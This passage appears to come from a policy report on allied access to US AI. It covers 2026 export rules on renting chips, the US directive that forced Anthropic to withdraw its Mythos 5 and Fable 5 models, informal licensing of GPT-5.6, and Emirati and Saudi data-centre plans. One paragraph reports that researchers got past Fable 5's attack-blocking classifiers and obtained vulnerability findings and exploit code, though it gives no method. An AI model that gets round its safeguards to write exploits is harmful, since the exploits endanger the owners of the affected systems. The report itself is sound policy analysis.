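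A separate restriction requires a licence for almost every shipment of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whatever the buyer's intended use, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. BIS can add more countries to the list, and has threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

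In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, said the four Southeast Asian countries chosen were hubs for chips on their way to China or for Chinese laboratories renting capacity. He was somewhat puzzled by Brazil's inclusion, although he noted its growing computing industry and looser rules on disclosing company ownership.

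The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, ending its tiers, national allocations and control on model weights. But Washington had already shown with its June directive to Anthropic that it could restrict particular models without a general rule.

The restriction on renting may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS also supported a bill that would have given it the authority to restrict renting, but the bill has not become law. The licence requirement for the five countries looks safer because it applies to shipments of physical goods, which BIS has long regulated.

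### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre could rent up to 758 of them to Chinese companies without crossing the 12,000,000 threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a rounded estimate of about 750 from the technology website TechCrunch. The number is smaller for newer chips. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed the threshold.

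A frontier-sized cluster of 100,000 H100s totals about 1.58 billion TPP, roughly 130 times the threshold. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete the 10^26 operations that the 2025 rule used to identify the most advanced models.

The threshold leaves room to train a good older model, but BIS requires a licence long before a Chinese tenant could compete with the leaders. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 758 chips, that would take about five months.

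WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the 2025 rule let a company export more than twice as much without a licence. But that allowance covered chips a buyer could import each year for its own use, while the new threshold covers capacity restricted companies can rent, so a law firm in Jakarta or a hospital in São Paulo could rent ten times as much without triggering it.

### Who gained and who lost

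The table compares what different buyers of H100-class chips would have faced under the 2025 rule with what they face now.

| Buyer | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | No licence, after certifying compliance | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Small orders free; larger ones limited by the national allocation or needing validation | No licence |
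| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Same as Poland | Licence for any quantity, decided case by case |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Licence or validation, with limits on where it could build | No licence if the supplier reports monthly |

Poland and other middle-tier countries that are not on the new lists are better off than they would have been under the 2025 rule. Their market has changed little since October 2026, except that suppliers and data centres must check customers more carefully.

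The five listed countries have lost the most. Under the 2025 rule, a Malaysian university could have bought 200 H100s after its supplier notified BIS, but it now needs a licence to buy even one. The new system has no national cap, so a large Malaysian project could in principle get more chips than the old allocation allowed, but only if BIS approves.

This treatment looks stranger beside the January 2026 rule on China, which allows case-by-case review of H200-class chip exports to China if the exporter meets certain conditions. BIS now uses the same wording for its review of sales to Malaysia and Singapore. The chances of approval may still differ, but a government in Southeast Asia could reasonably ask what it had gained by being friendlier to the United States.

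American cloud companies gain an advantage over local rivals in all five countries. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore. He expects operators with Chinese customers to suffer most, but he also expects the rule to affect telephone companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects, because they want to own their chips. Companies that rent from an American cloud provider will notice less. The rule therefore makes it harder for a state to own its computing power and easier to rent it from the suppliers over which Washington has most control, which is the opposite of what a government worried about losing access would want.

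Israel isn't among the five, but its substantial chip-design industry faces a different problem. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that factories will now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer is approved or authorised, and that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised. Those without earlier approval face immediate disruption. This matters for long-run access because local chip design is one of the few ways a smaller state might reduce its dependence on Nvidia. The same law firm notes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

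### How the affected governments responded

Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded on 17 November by saying that Singapore could facilitate American checks on companies there. He said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get round them. In 2025, Nvidia recorded 22 per cent of its global chip revenue as sales to Singapore, but only 1 per cent of the chips were used there. Wong thought the country could manage a fall in the trade that merely passes through, but he was more concerned about chips for local companies and data centres.

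On the same day, Singapore's digital minister and the head of BIS met and agreed to work on practical arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology. A government spokesperson had already defended Singapore as a trusted business hub (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Singapore was asking the United States for better assurance of access and offering inspections in return.

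Malaysia had more to lose because it had attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the American rule, though he was unsure how it would affect their financing. CNA reports that some Malaysian data-centre deals were on hold even before the rule came out. Hendrichs expects companies with Chinese links to face delays of months on new projects, because lenders won't finance a building without knowing when the chips will arrive.

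None of the five governments is known to have responded by turning to Chinese chips. Malaysia had come close earlier, in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would build a national AI system on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later. The week before the announcement, when BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it had warned companies that using Ascend chips could breach American export controls. Malaysia's retreat resembles South Korea's decision to drop the French plutonium plant in 1976.

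The lack of any switch in November 2026 is weaker evidence, because it covers only the first two weeks. The 90-day deadline had not passed, and BIS had yet to show how many licences it would grant. Changing suppliers also takes time, since engineers have to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips. Private companies might buy Chinese chips without their governments announcing it.

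## The withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Many of the users who lost access were in allied countries, so the episode is the most direct test yet of access assurance for AI. Chip controls do harm more slowly, because a data centre that loses its supplier can keep using the chips it already has, while a customer who rents a closed model has no copy to keep running.

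### From wider access to a shutdown

Two months earlier, Anthropic had given about 50 organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to let defenders fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

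Foreign institutions also wanted Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported in April that British banks would soon get it. By mid-May, European governments were seeking it for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* relays a list of fourteen of those countries, including France, Germany, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access, so some probably still had none when the directive came.

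Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with "classifiers", smaller AI systems that block requests resembling a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the classifiers and got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

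The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Its other models stayed available.

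The directive, as Anthropic described it, named Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This matters for the fifteen countries because most Glasswing partners abroad had signed up for the older Mythos Preview and, on that wording, could have kept using it. The public Fable 5 was a bigger loss for most foreign users.

The government published neither the directive nor its evidence, so the most detailed account of the danger comes from the company that wanted the order lifted. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the directive kept very little from foreign attackers. The government may have worried less about this technique than about the capabilities a better one would unlock, since Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 outperforms all but the most skilled human security experts.

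On 26 June Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, about 100 organisations regained access to the model. Anthropic described them as American. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nearly nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

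Anthropic's concessions included training a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with the testing, and computing power for government research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

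### From controlling chips to controlling use

American export controls on AI had previously covered transfers, such as shipping a chip to Malaysia or copying model weights to a server in Poland. Even the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 let foreign customers use closed models over the internet, but the June 2026 directive restricted that use.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters usually concern specific customers and often precede a public rule. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

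Lawyers at Mayer Brown explain the letter's legal basis in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The letter cites a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep goods from military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. To apply either to Fable, the Commerce Department had to make two new claims.

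The first claim is that a model is itself a controlled technology, separate from its weights or source code. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not identify that item. The second claim is that letting someone use a model remotely counts as exporting it. When a customer in Paris sends a question to an American server, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred.

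The November 2026 rule on renting chips raises much the same problem, and the courts may not settle it soon. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June directive, but the government lifted the controls within weeks, which could make the case moot.

A state can't necessarily avoid this kind of control by hosting the servers at home. The licence requirement also covered transfers within a foreign country, so it would have applied to a closed model in a French data centre. France could physically stop American officials from switching off the machines, but to obey the law, an American developer would still have to stop serving its French customers. A model that depends on the developer for updates or login checks would then soon be of limited use.

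### GPT-5.6 and informal licensing

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but says companies might find it hard to refuse early access.

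OpenAI was the next company to face a request. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

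On 17 July CNBC reported that the government would now decide which companies could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. It would do so through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House denied this in the same report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). An official said that the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

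The denial is formally correct, since no statute requires a developer to get approval for a new model, and Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create such a requirement without one. But the denial is harder to reconcile with Altman's account of how OpenAI chose its first customers. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so even a polite request carried a threat. The claim about future partner lists is less certain because it comes from one unnamed person.

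People with different politics have described the result as licensing. Adam Conner argued this in a piece for the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank closer to Republicans, had called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restricting access departed from the president's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Risk analysts at RANE (2026) thought the limits might help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

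Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. A foreign ministry that depends on an American model would most need to know whether the framework stopped such sharing.

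Other signals in November were mixed. On the 4th, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, a senior Pentagon official promised that a government task force would set out all the laws that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two". Four days later, AP reported that the Commerce Department's small model-testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The AP story, which Broadband Breakfast carried as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), also said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

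Congress could replace this with a published procedure. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill on frontier AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The changes the roundup describes concern incident reports, audits and state laws, and none would guarantee access for customers abroad.

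### What the episode did to access assurance

Before June, an allied government could reasonably assume that Washington would exempt it from restrictions aimed at rivals. The June directive restricted a Canadian hospital in the same way as a Chinese intelligence agency. When the Commerce Department began to make exceptions, it granted them to American organisations first.

Woodward and Rogoyski add that foreign customers had no contractual remedy. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access as part of a broader strategy. Such a guarantee would have to bind the American government as well as the developer, because Anthropic complied with the directive despite objecting to it.

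American officials tried to reassure their partners. Lutnick led talks on expanding access to advanced models at the G7 summit in France that month, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The State Department told The National that protecting critical technologies was compatible with Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The administration was also running a programme to promote American AI abroad. A consultant quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) thought the directive might be a one-off. Companies in the programme will still need contingency plans in case the government makes part of their product unavailable, according to the article.

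The nineteen-day withdrawal did modest practical damage. Foreign users lost two models that had been public or in limited release for three days, and they could return to the older models they had used the week before. American customers also lost access. Signing a contract with a second American supplier would offer a government little protection against another such order, because within two weeks Washington had also limited OpenAI's newest models.

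The harm from a future withdrawal would depend on what Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, a ministry that loses Fable can switch to something almost as good. If the gap grows while progress is fast, they expect Washington to restrict access more aggressively. They advise middle powers to seek a supply-chain position that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

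The events of June 2026 give some reason to doubt that such leverage works at short notice. The directive made no exception for the Netherlands, which is home to ASML, or for South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need. Their leverage may be more useful in negotiations over a permanent system, where they would have time to use it.

### What governments committed, and when

At the G7 summit, days after the directive, there was much talk of "tech sovereignty", but leaders also knew they couldn't rely only on homegrown AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. If the loss of assurance drives states to build their own AI, new funding should follow. But the best-known funding commitments by seven national governments and the European Union predate the directive.

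| Government | Commitment | Date | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | About $1.25 billion for a national AI programme | March 2024 | Five-year public budget |
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing capacity | April 2024 | Multi-year public budget |
| France | €109 billion, mostly for data centres | February 2025 | Pledges, largely private and foreign |
| European Union | €20 billion for very large computing centres | February 2025 | Target combining public and private money |
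| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit | June 2025 | Multi-year ceiling |
| Germany | €1 billion computing centre in Munich | November 2025 | Investment by Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion for domestic models | December 2025 | Five-year plan |
| South Korea | About 10 trillion won for AI | December 2025 | One-year public budget |

The French figure is the largest and one of the least firm, because it counts investors' promises to build over many years. South Korea's is much closer to actual spending, because it is a budget for 2026 alone. India's programme had made tens of thousands of processors available to researchers by early 2026, and the Munich centre had opened. The headline figures for the multi-year government plans are the most that governments may spend, and they had paid out less than that by June.

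On 8 June, four days before the directive, Germany's National Security Council agreed to set up an AI Security Institute. The decision carried out a commitment that Germany had made in Seoul in 2024, as LawAI explains, and was not a response to the directive. The institute will help the government understand frontier models, but won't train any.

A new budget that a government publicly tied to the directive would be good evidence for the claim that weaker assurance leads states to build. None of the governments in the table is known to have produced one by the end of November 2026. Most of them set their budgets once a year, so five months is a short time to look for a change. Some governments and analysts have proposed that middle powers pool their money for a joint frontier model, but a proposal is weaker evidence than a budget because it doesn't commit any money.

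Doubt about the United States could still have been a motive, despite the early dates. France and Canada both had reasons to worry about American reliability in 2025, long before they lost access to a model. But that motive fits the Munich centre poorly, because the centre depends on Nvidia's chips and cooperation.

### What happened with satellite navigation

The satellite navigation precedent spans several decades. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. The United States added errors to the civilian signal that could put a position off by as much as 100 metres, but its own military receivers could remove them. President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, and in 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the ability to add these errors.

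Russia's GLONASS is a poor example of lost assurance because the Soviet Union began it in the 1970s as a military rival to GPS. Governments built the four later systems for more varied reasons.

| System | Timetable | Approximate cost | Doubt about GPS as a motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiDou (China) | Approved 1994; global service 2020 | $10 billion, by outside estimates | Strong, mainly military |
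| Galileo (EU) | Proposed 1999; first services 2016 | €10 billion | Strong, alongside industrial policy |
| NavIC (India) | Approved 2006; seven satellites in orbit by 2016 | $350 million | Strong, mainly military |
| QZSS (Japan) | First satellite 2010; four-satellite service 2018 | $526 million for three satellites, plus ground stations | Weak |

Europe began planning Galileo while the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal, but gave its final approval in 2002, almost two years after the degradation ended. Its leaders worried about what the United States might do in a later crisis. President Chirac of France warned that without its own system Europe would become a vassal. Governments also wanted contracts for their space companies. They expected businesses to pay for much of the system, but the private financing collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the funding.

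It is easier to tell why China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, than which event prompted it. A retired Chinese colonel later claimed that the army lost track of missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996 because the GPS signal failed. If he is right, the failure may have made BeiDou more urgent, but China had already approved the project in 1994.

Indians often trace NavIC, their satellite navigation system, to the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when, by their account, the United States refused to provide GPS data for the area. The government approved the system in 2006. It cost little because it covers only India and its surroundings, but it has been hard to maintain. Atomic clocks failed on several satellites, and by mid-2025 only four could still provide positions.

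Japan, a close American ally, designed its satellites to work with GPS. They pass high overhead, so their signals reach streets where tall buildings block signals from satellites lower in the sky. Japan spent a lot of money on a national system while still trusting GPS, much as a government today might pay for a model that handles its own language well.

Many rich countries, including Canada and Australia, have not built their own satellite navigation systems. Britain is the most instructive case because it lost its place in Galileo's encrypted service for governments and armed forces when it left the European Union. In 2018 it set aside £92 million to study a British alternative, but two years later it dropped the plan, which would have cost billions.

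Countries that never built a satellite navigation system still benefited from the systems others built. An ordinary phone now combines signals from several satellite constellations, so a user in Australia depends less on the United States than in 1999, at no cost to the Australian government. This works because every operator broadcasts a free civilian signal. The owner of a closed AI model, however, can choose its customers, so a new supplier helps other states only if it is willing to serve them or publishes its model's weights.

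A supplier can also commit itself more firmly with GPS than with a hosted AI model. The United States made its promise not to degrade the GPS signal hard to reverse by ordering satellites without the feature that degraded it, although it could still jam GPS in a particular region. The United States can also promise an ally continued access to a model on an American server, but nothing in the equipment would prevent it from breaking that promise.

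## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: buying capacity

The United Arab Emirates has tried harder than most smaller states to reach the frontier. It trains its own models, but its largest project is a set of data centres that American companies will operate. Saudi Arabia launched its main AI company later and is following a similar plan. Hosting data centres can bring many advanced chips into a country, but it doesn't necessarily give the host control of them.

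### Models first, then a campus

The Emirates adopted a national AI strategy and appointed a minister for AI in 2017. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that leads the programme, was founded in 2018, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in 2019, according to Gulf News' *Pioneering AI*.

In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published the weights of its Falcon models, the largest of which had 180 billion parameters. The same year, a G42 company released Jais, an Arabic and English model. Bilal Baloch notes in an Atlantic Council article (2026) that Arabic makes up only about 0.6 per cent of the training data of leading models, although more than 400 million people speak it natively. The institute later trained Falcon Arabic on text originally written in Arabic instead of machine translations. In September 2026 MBZUAI announced six K2 Horizon models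 with up to 375 billion parameters, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of capacity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to Khaleej Times' *How UAE is building AI power through infrastructure, talent* (2026).

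The first 200 megawatts (MW) of the Abu Dhabi campus are due by the end of 2026. In June, officials promised 500 MW by year-end, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), but later reports again gave 200 MW. By August, the builders had enclosed two 100 MW halls and were installing equipment, an executive told Khaleej Times (*Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). In late October, it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed, and the rest was only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

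Reports differ on how much of the campus $30 billion would cover. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reported that the Emirati AI minister put the cost at more than $30 billion, apparently for the whole campus. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone, which is more plausible given the price of chips.

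A much larger figure, about $148 billion since 2024, also circulates. It matches the 543 billion dirhams of "AI-linked" investment up to the end of 2025 that Al Bayan reports without a breakdown. By Baloch's count, Gulf sovereign funds, including Saudi Arabia's, put just over $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. The $148 billion therefore probably includes pledges, foreign companies' money or Emirati investments abroad, and it is a poor guide to what the UAE has spent on its own AI.

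### The terms of access

In 2025 Washington agreed in principle to let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. That November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. There is no reliable public count of deliveries, but the Emirati ambassador to Washington said in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived and more were on the way (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026).

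The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) has let approved recipients import advanced AI chips without a licence since 10 July, so there is no longer a fixed number of licensed chips to compare with deliveries. The approved recipients are Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. State-owned corporations don't qualify as government agencies, so the national oil company ADNOC would still need its own approval. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, warn exporters to check every end user as well as the buyer.

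G42 and Core42 have this privilege only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again, and the Commerce Secretary decides on applications after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Export-control experts had never seen such a condition and didn't know whether registering in an American state would satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Bloomberg reported that G42 has held talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

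The Emirates had already made other concessions. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, in 2024. The government then agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, Reuters reports. The Emirates and its partners have committed to build 5.7 GW of computing capacity in the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE 'ahead of schedule' to invest $1.4 trillion in US* (2026). That is more than is planned for the entire Abu Dhabi campus.

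Other countries may find it hard to get these terms. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the Emirates is the only member of its new export-control group that does not belong to the multilateral control regimes. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the rule because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, had secretly bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company. US officials justified the rule by citing the country's investment in the United States and its help against Iran. Most smaller states have neither a trillion dollars to invest nor a comparable military role.

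### Who could stop the machines

The Emirates controls the land and electricity supply, so it could shut down Stargate UAE, but keeping it useful without American cooperation would be much harder. OpenAI could withdraw its models, or Washington could order it to. A directive like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would also apply to servers in Abu Dhabi.

Owning chips gives G42 stronger control. The company could keep running a Falcon model on them if its exemption ended in April 2027, because the exemption covers the supply of chips and its end would not switch them off. It could also run a downloaded Chinese model, though that would be hard to reconcile with the promise to cut AI ties with China. But without the exemption G42 would struggle to replace or expand its hardware, and the July rule leaves other American restrictions on military and prohibited uses in force.

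Some Emirati companies promise more independence than this. The chief executive of Aleria, which sells "sovereign" AI systems, told The National that a country needs "full control". Yet Aleria is placing the first 8,640 chips from a major Nvidia order in the United States, with newer systems due to arrive in the Emirates later. American courts and agencies can reach chips there more easily than chips in Abu Dhabi.

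Gulf investors are also among the main backers of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Al Bayan. A minority stake might give an investor influence, but it does not include a copy of the model weights. The June directive also did not exempt shareholders' countries.

### Humain's targets and its chips

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The state-owned oil company Aramco bought 49 per cent of the company on 1 November 2026, and the kingdom's Public Investment Fund kept the rest, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

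Humain's plans have grown quickly. Under its original agreement with Nvidia, it planned 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. It now aims for 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), but its firm orders are much smaller.

| Project | Target | Latest known progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, within a campus of up to 5 GW | Two 100 MW buildings enclosed by August 2026 |
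| Humain as a whole | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 | 14 MW of new Nvidia systems due in late 2026 |
| Oxagon campus, with the Saudi firm DataVolt | 360 MW first phase, 1.5 GW in all | First 100 MW under construction |

No reliable public figure exists for how much computing capacity Humain operates today. The 14 MW due in late 2026 (about 6,000 chips) would be less than 1 per cent of the 2027 target. Another 70 MW should follow from mid-2027, but that part of the deal still needs final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

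In November a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Just under half is for chips totalling about 25 MW, and the rest is for substations and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. This suggests Humain is preparing to expand, but a grid connection can go unused for years. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* reports that the first Oxagon capacity is expected in 2028 and that Saudi Arabia has already scaled back Neom, the wider development around it, because of rising costs and low oil prices.

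### Gulf models and foreign tenants

Gulf models have remained behind the best American ones. In September 2023 Falcon 180B scored about 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4, released six months earlier, scored 86 per cent. Falcon 180B was still among the strongest open-weight models of its time.

In September 2025 MBZUAI reported that its K2 Think model scored 81 per cent on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. OpenAI had reported 94.6 per cent for GPT-5 the month before. The gap probably understates the difference in ability, because the best models were already close to full marks. But K2 Think had only 32 billion parameters and was much cheaper to run. Researchers at ETH Zurich disputed MBZUAI's evaluation, partly because the training data included some problems from the other tests MBZUAI used.

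K2 Think was also a further-trained version of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but MBZUAI built the next version on its own base model. No independent test result is known for the largest K2 Horizon model, so its distance from the 2026 frontier is uncertain. The Gulf has no model in the top fifty that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Baloch, a partner at an Abu Dhabi venture capital firm, argues that the region's prospects are good but accepts that none of this work "yet claims frontier capability".

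Hardware may not be the obstacle for much longer. At Humain's ratio of about 6,000 chips to 14 MW, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could run roughly 86,000 chips, which is within the range developers use for frontier training. MBZUAI's Spring Fu told Khaleej Times that people take longer to acquire than computing power. A national laboratory would also need permission to use the machines.

Most of the announced capacity is for uses other than Falcon. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models. The ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population, which would mean exporting computing services.

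State companies are among the customers for foreign models, and can use American systems alongside local ones. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that ADNOC already had a 70-billion-parameter model developed with the Emirati company AIQ when it announced on 2 November that it would use OpenAI's platform to plan production and trade.

Saudi Arabia is selling capacity too. An unnamed American client will take 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's latest Nvidia plan, and the cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon. Foreign tenants help pay for buildings, power lines and trained technicians. But a state that has promised its best chips to tenants can't train a national model on chips that good unless it breaks those contracts or buys more.

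### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 showed that outsiders could also stop the machines by attacking the data centres. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Stargate UAE is not known to have been hit, but in April Iran's armed forces named it as a potential target in a video with a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

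Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials were revising the five-gigawatt plan. Four of them expected a network of smaller sites instead of one campus, and officials were considering underground buildings and air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. These accounts are compatible, since the reported changes mainly affect later phases and construction of the first phase has continued.

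Spreading the chips across several sites reduces the damage an attack can do, but it costs more because each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Large training runs work best with chips close together, because the chips constantly exchange results. Answering customers' questions is easier to divide between sites, so dispersal would favour hosting models over training them.

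Saudi Arabia has also faced attacks. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people on 10 October, and the kingdom then postponed the investment conference where Humain's chief executive was due to speak. There is no evidence of damage to Humain's sites, but investors may well demand better terms.

The same war improved the Emirates' access to chips. The July rule cites the country's "key role" in the American campaign against Iran as a reason for treating it more favourably.

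### Why the Gulf is building

Economic diversification is the simplest explanation for the Emirati programme. The national strategy and G42 both predate Washington's restrictions on advanced AI chips and its retreat from AI safety norms. The Emirati government wants to raise the digital economy's share of national output from nearly 12 per cent to more than 20 per cent by 2031, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE bets on Artificial Intelligence supremacy to power digital future* (2026). Saudi Arabia also wants to rely less on oil.

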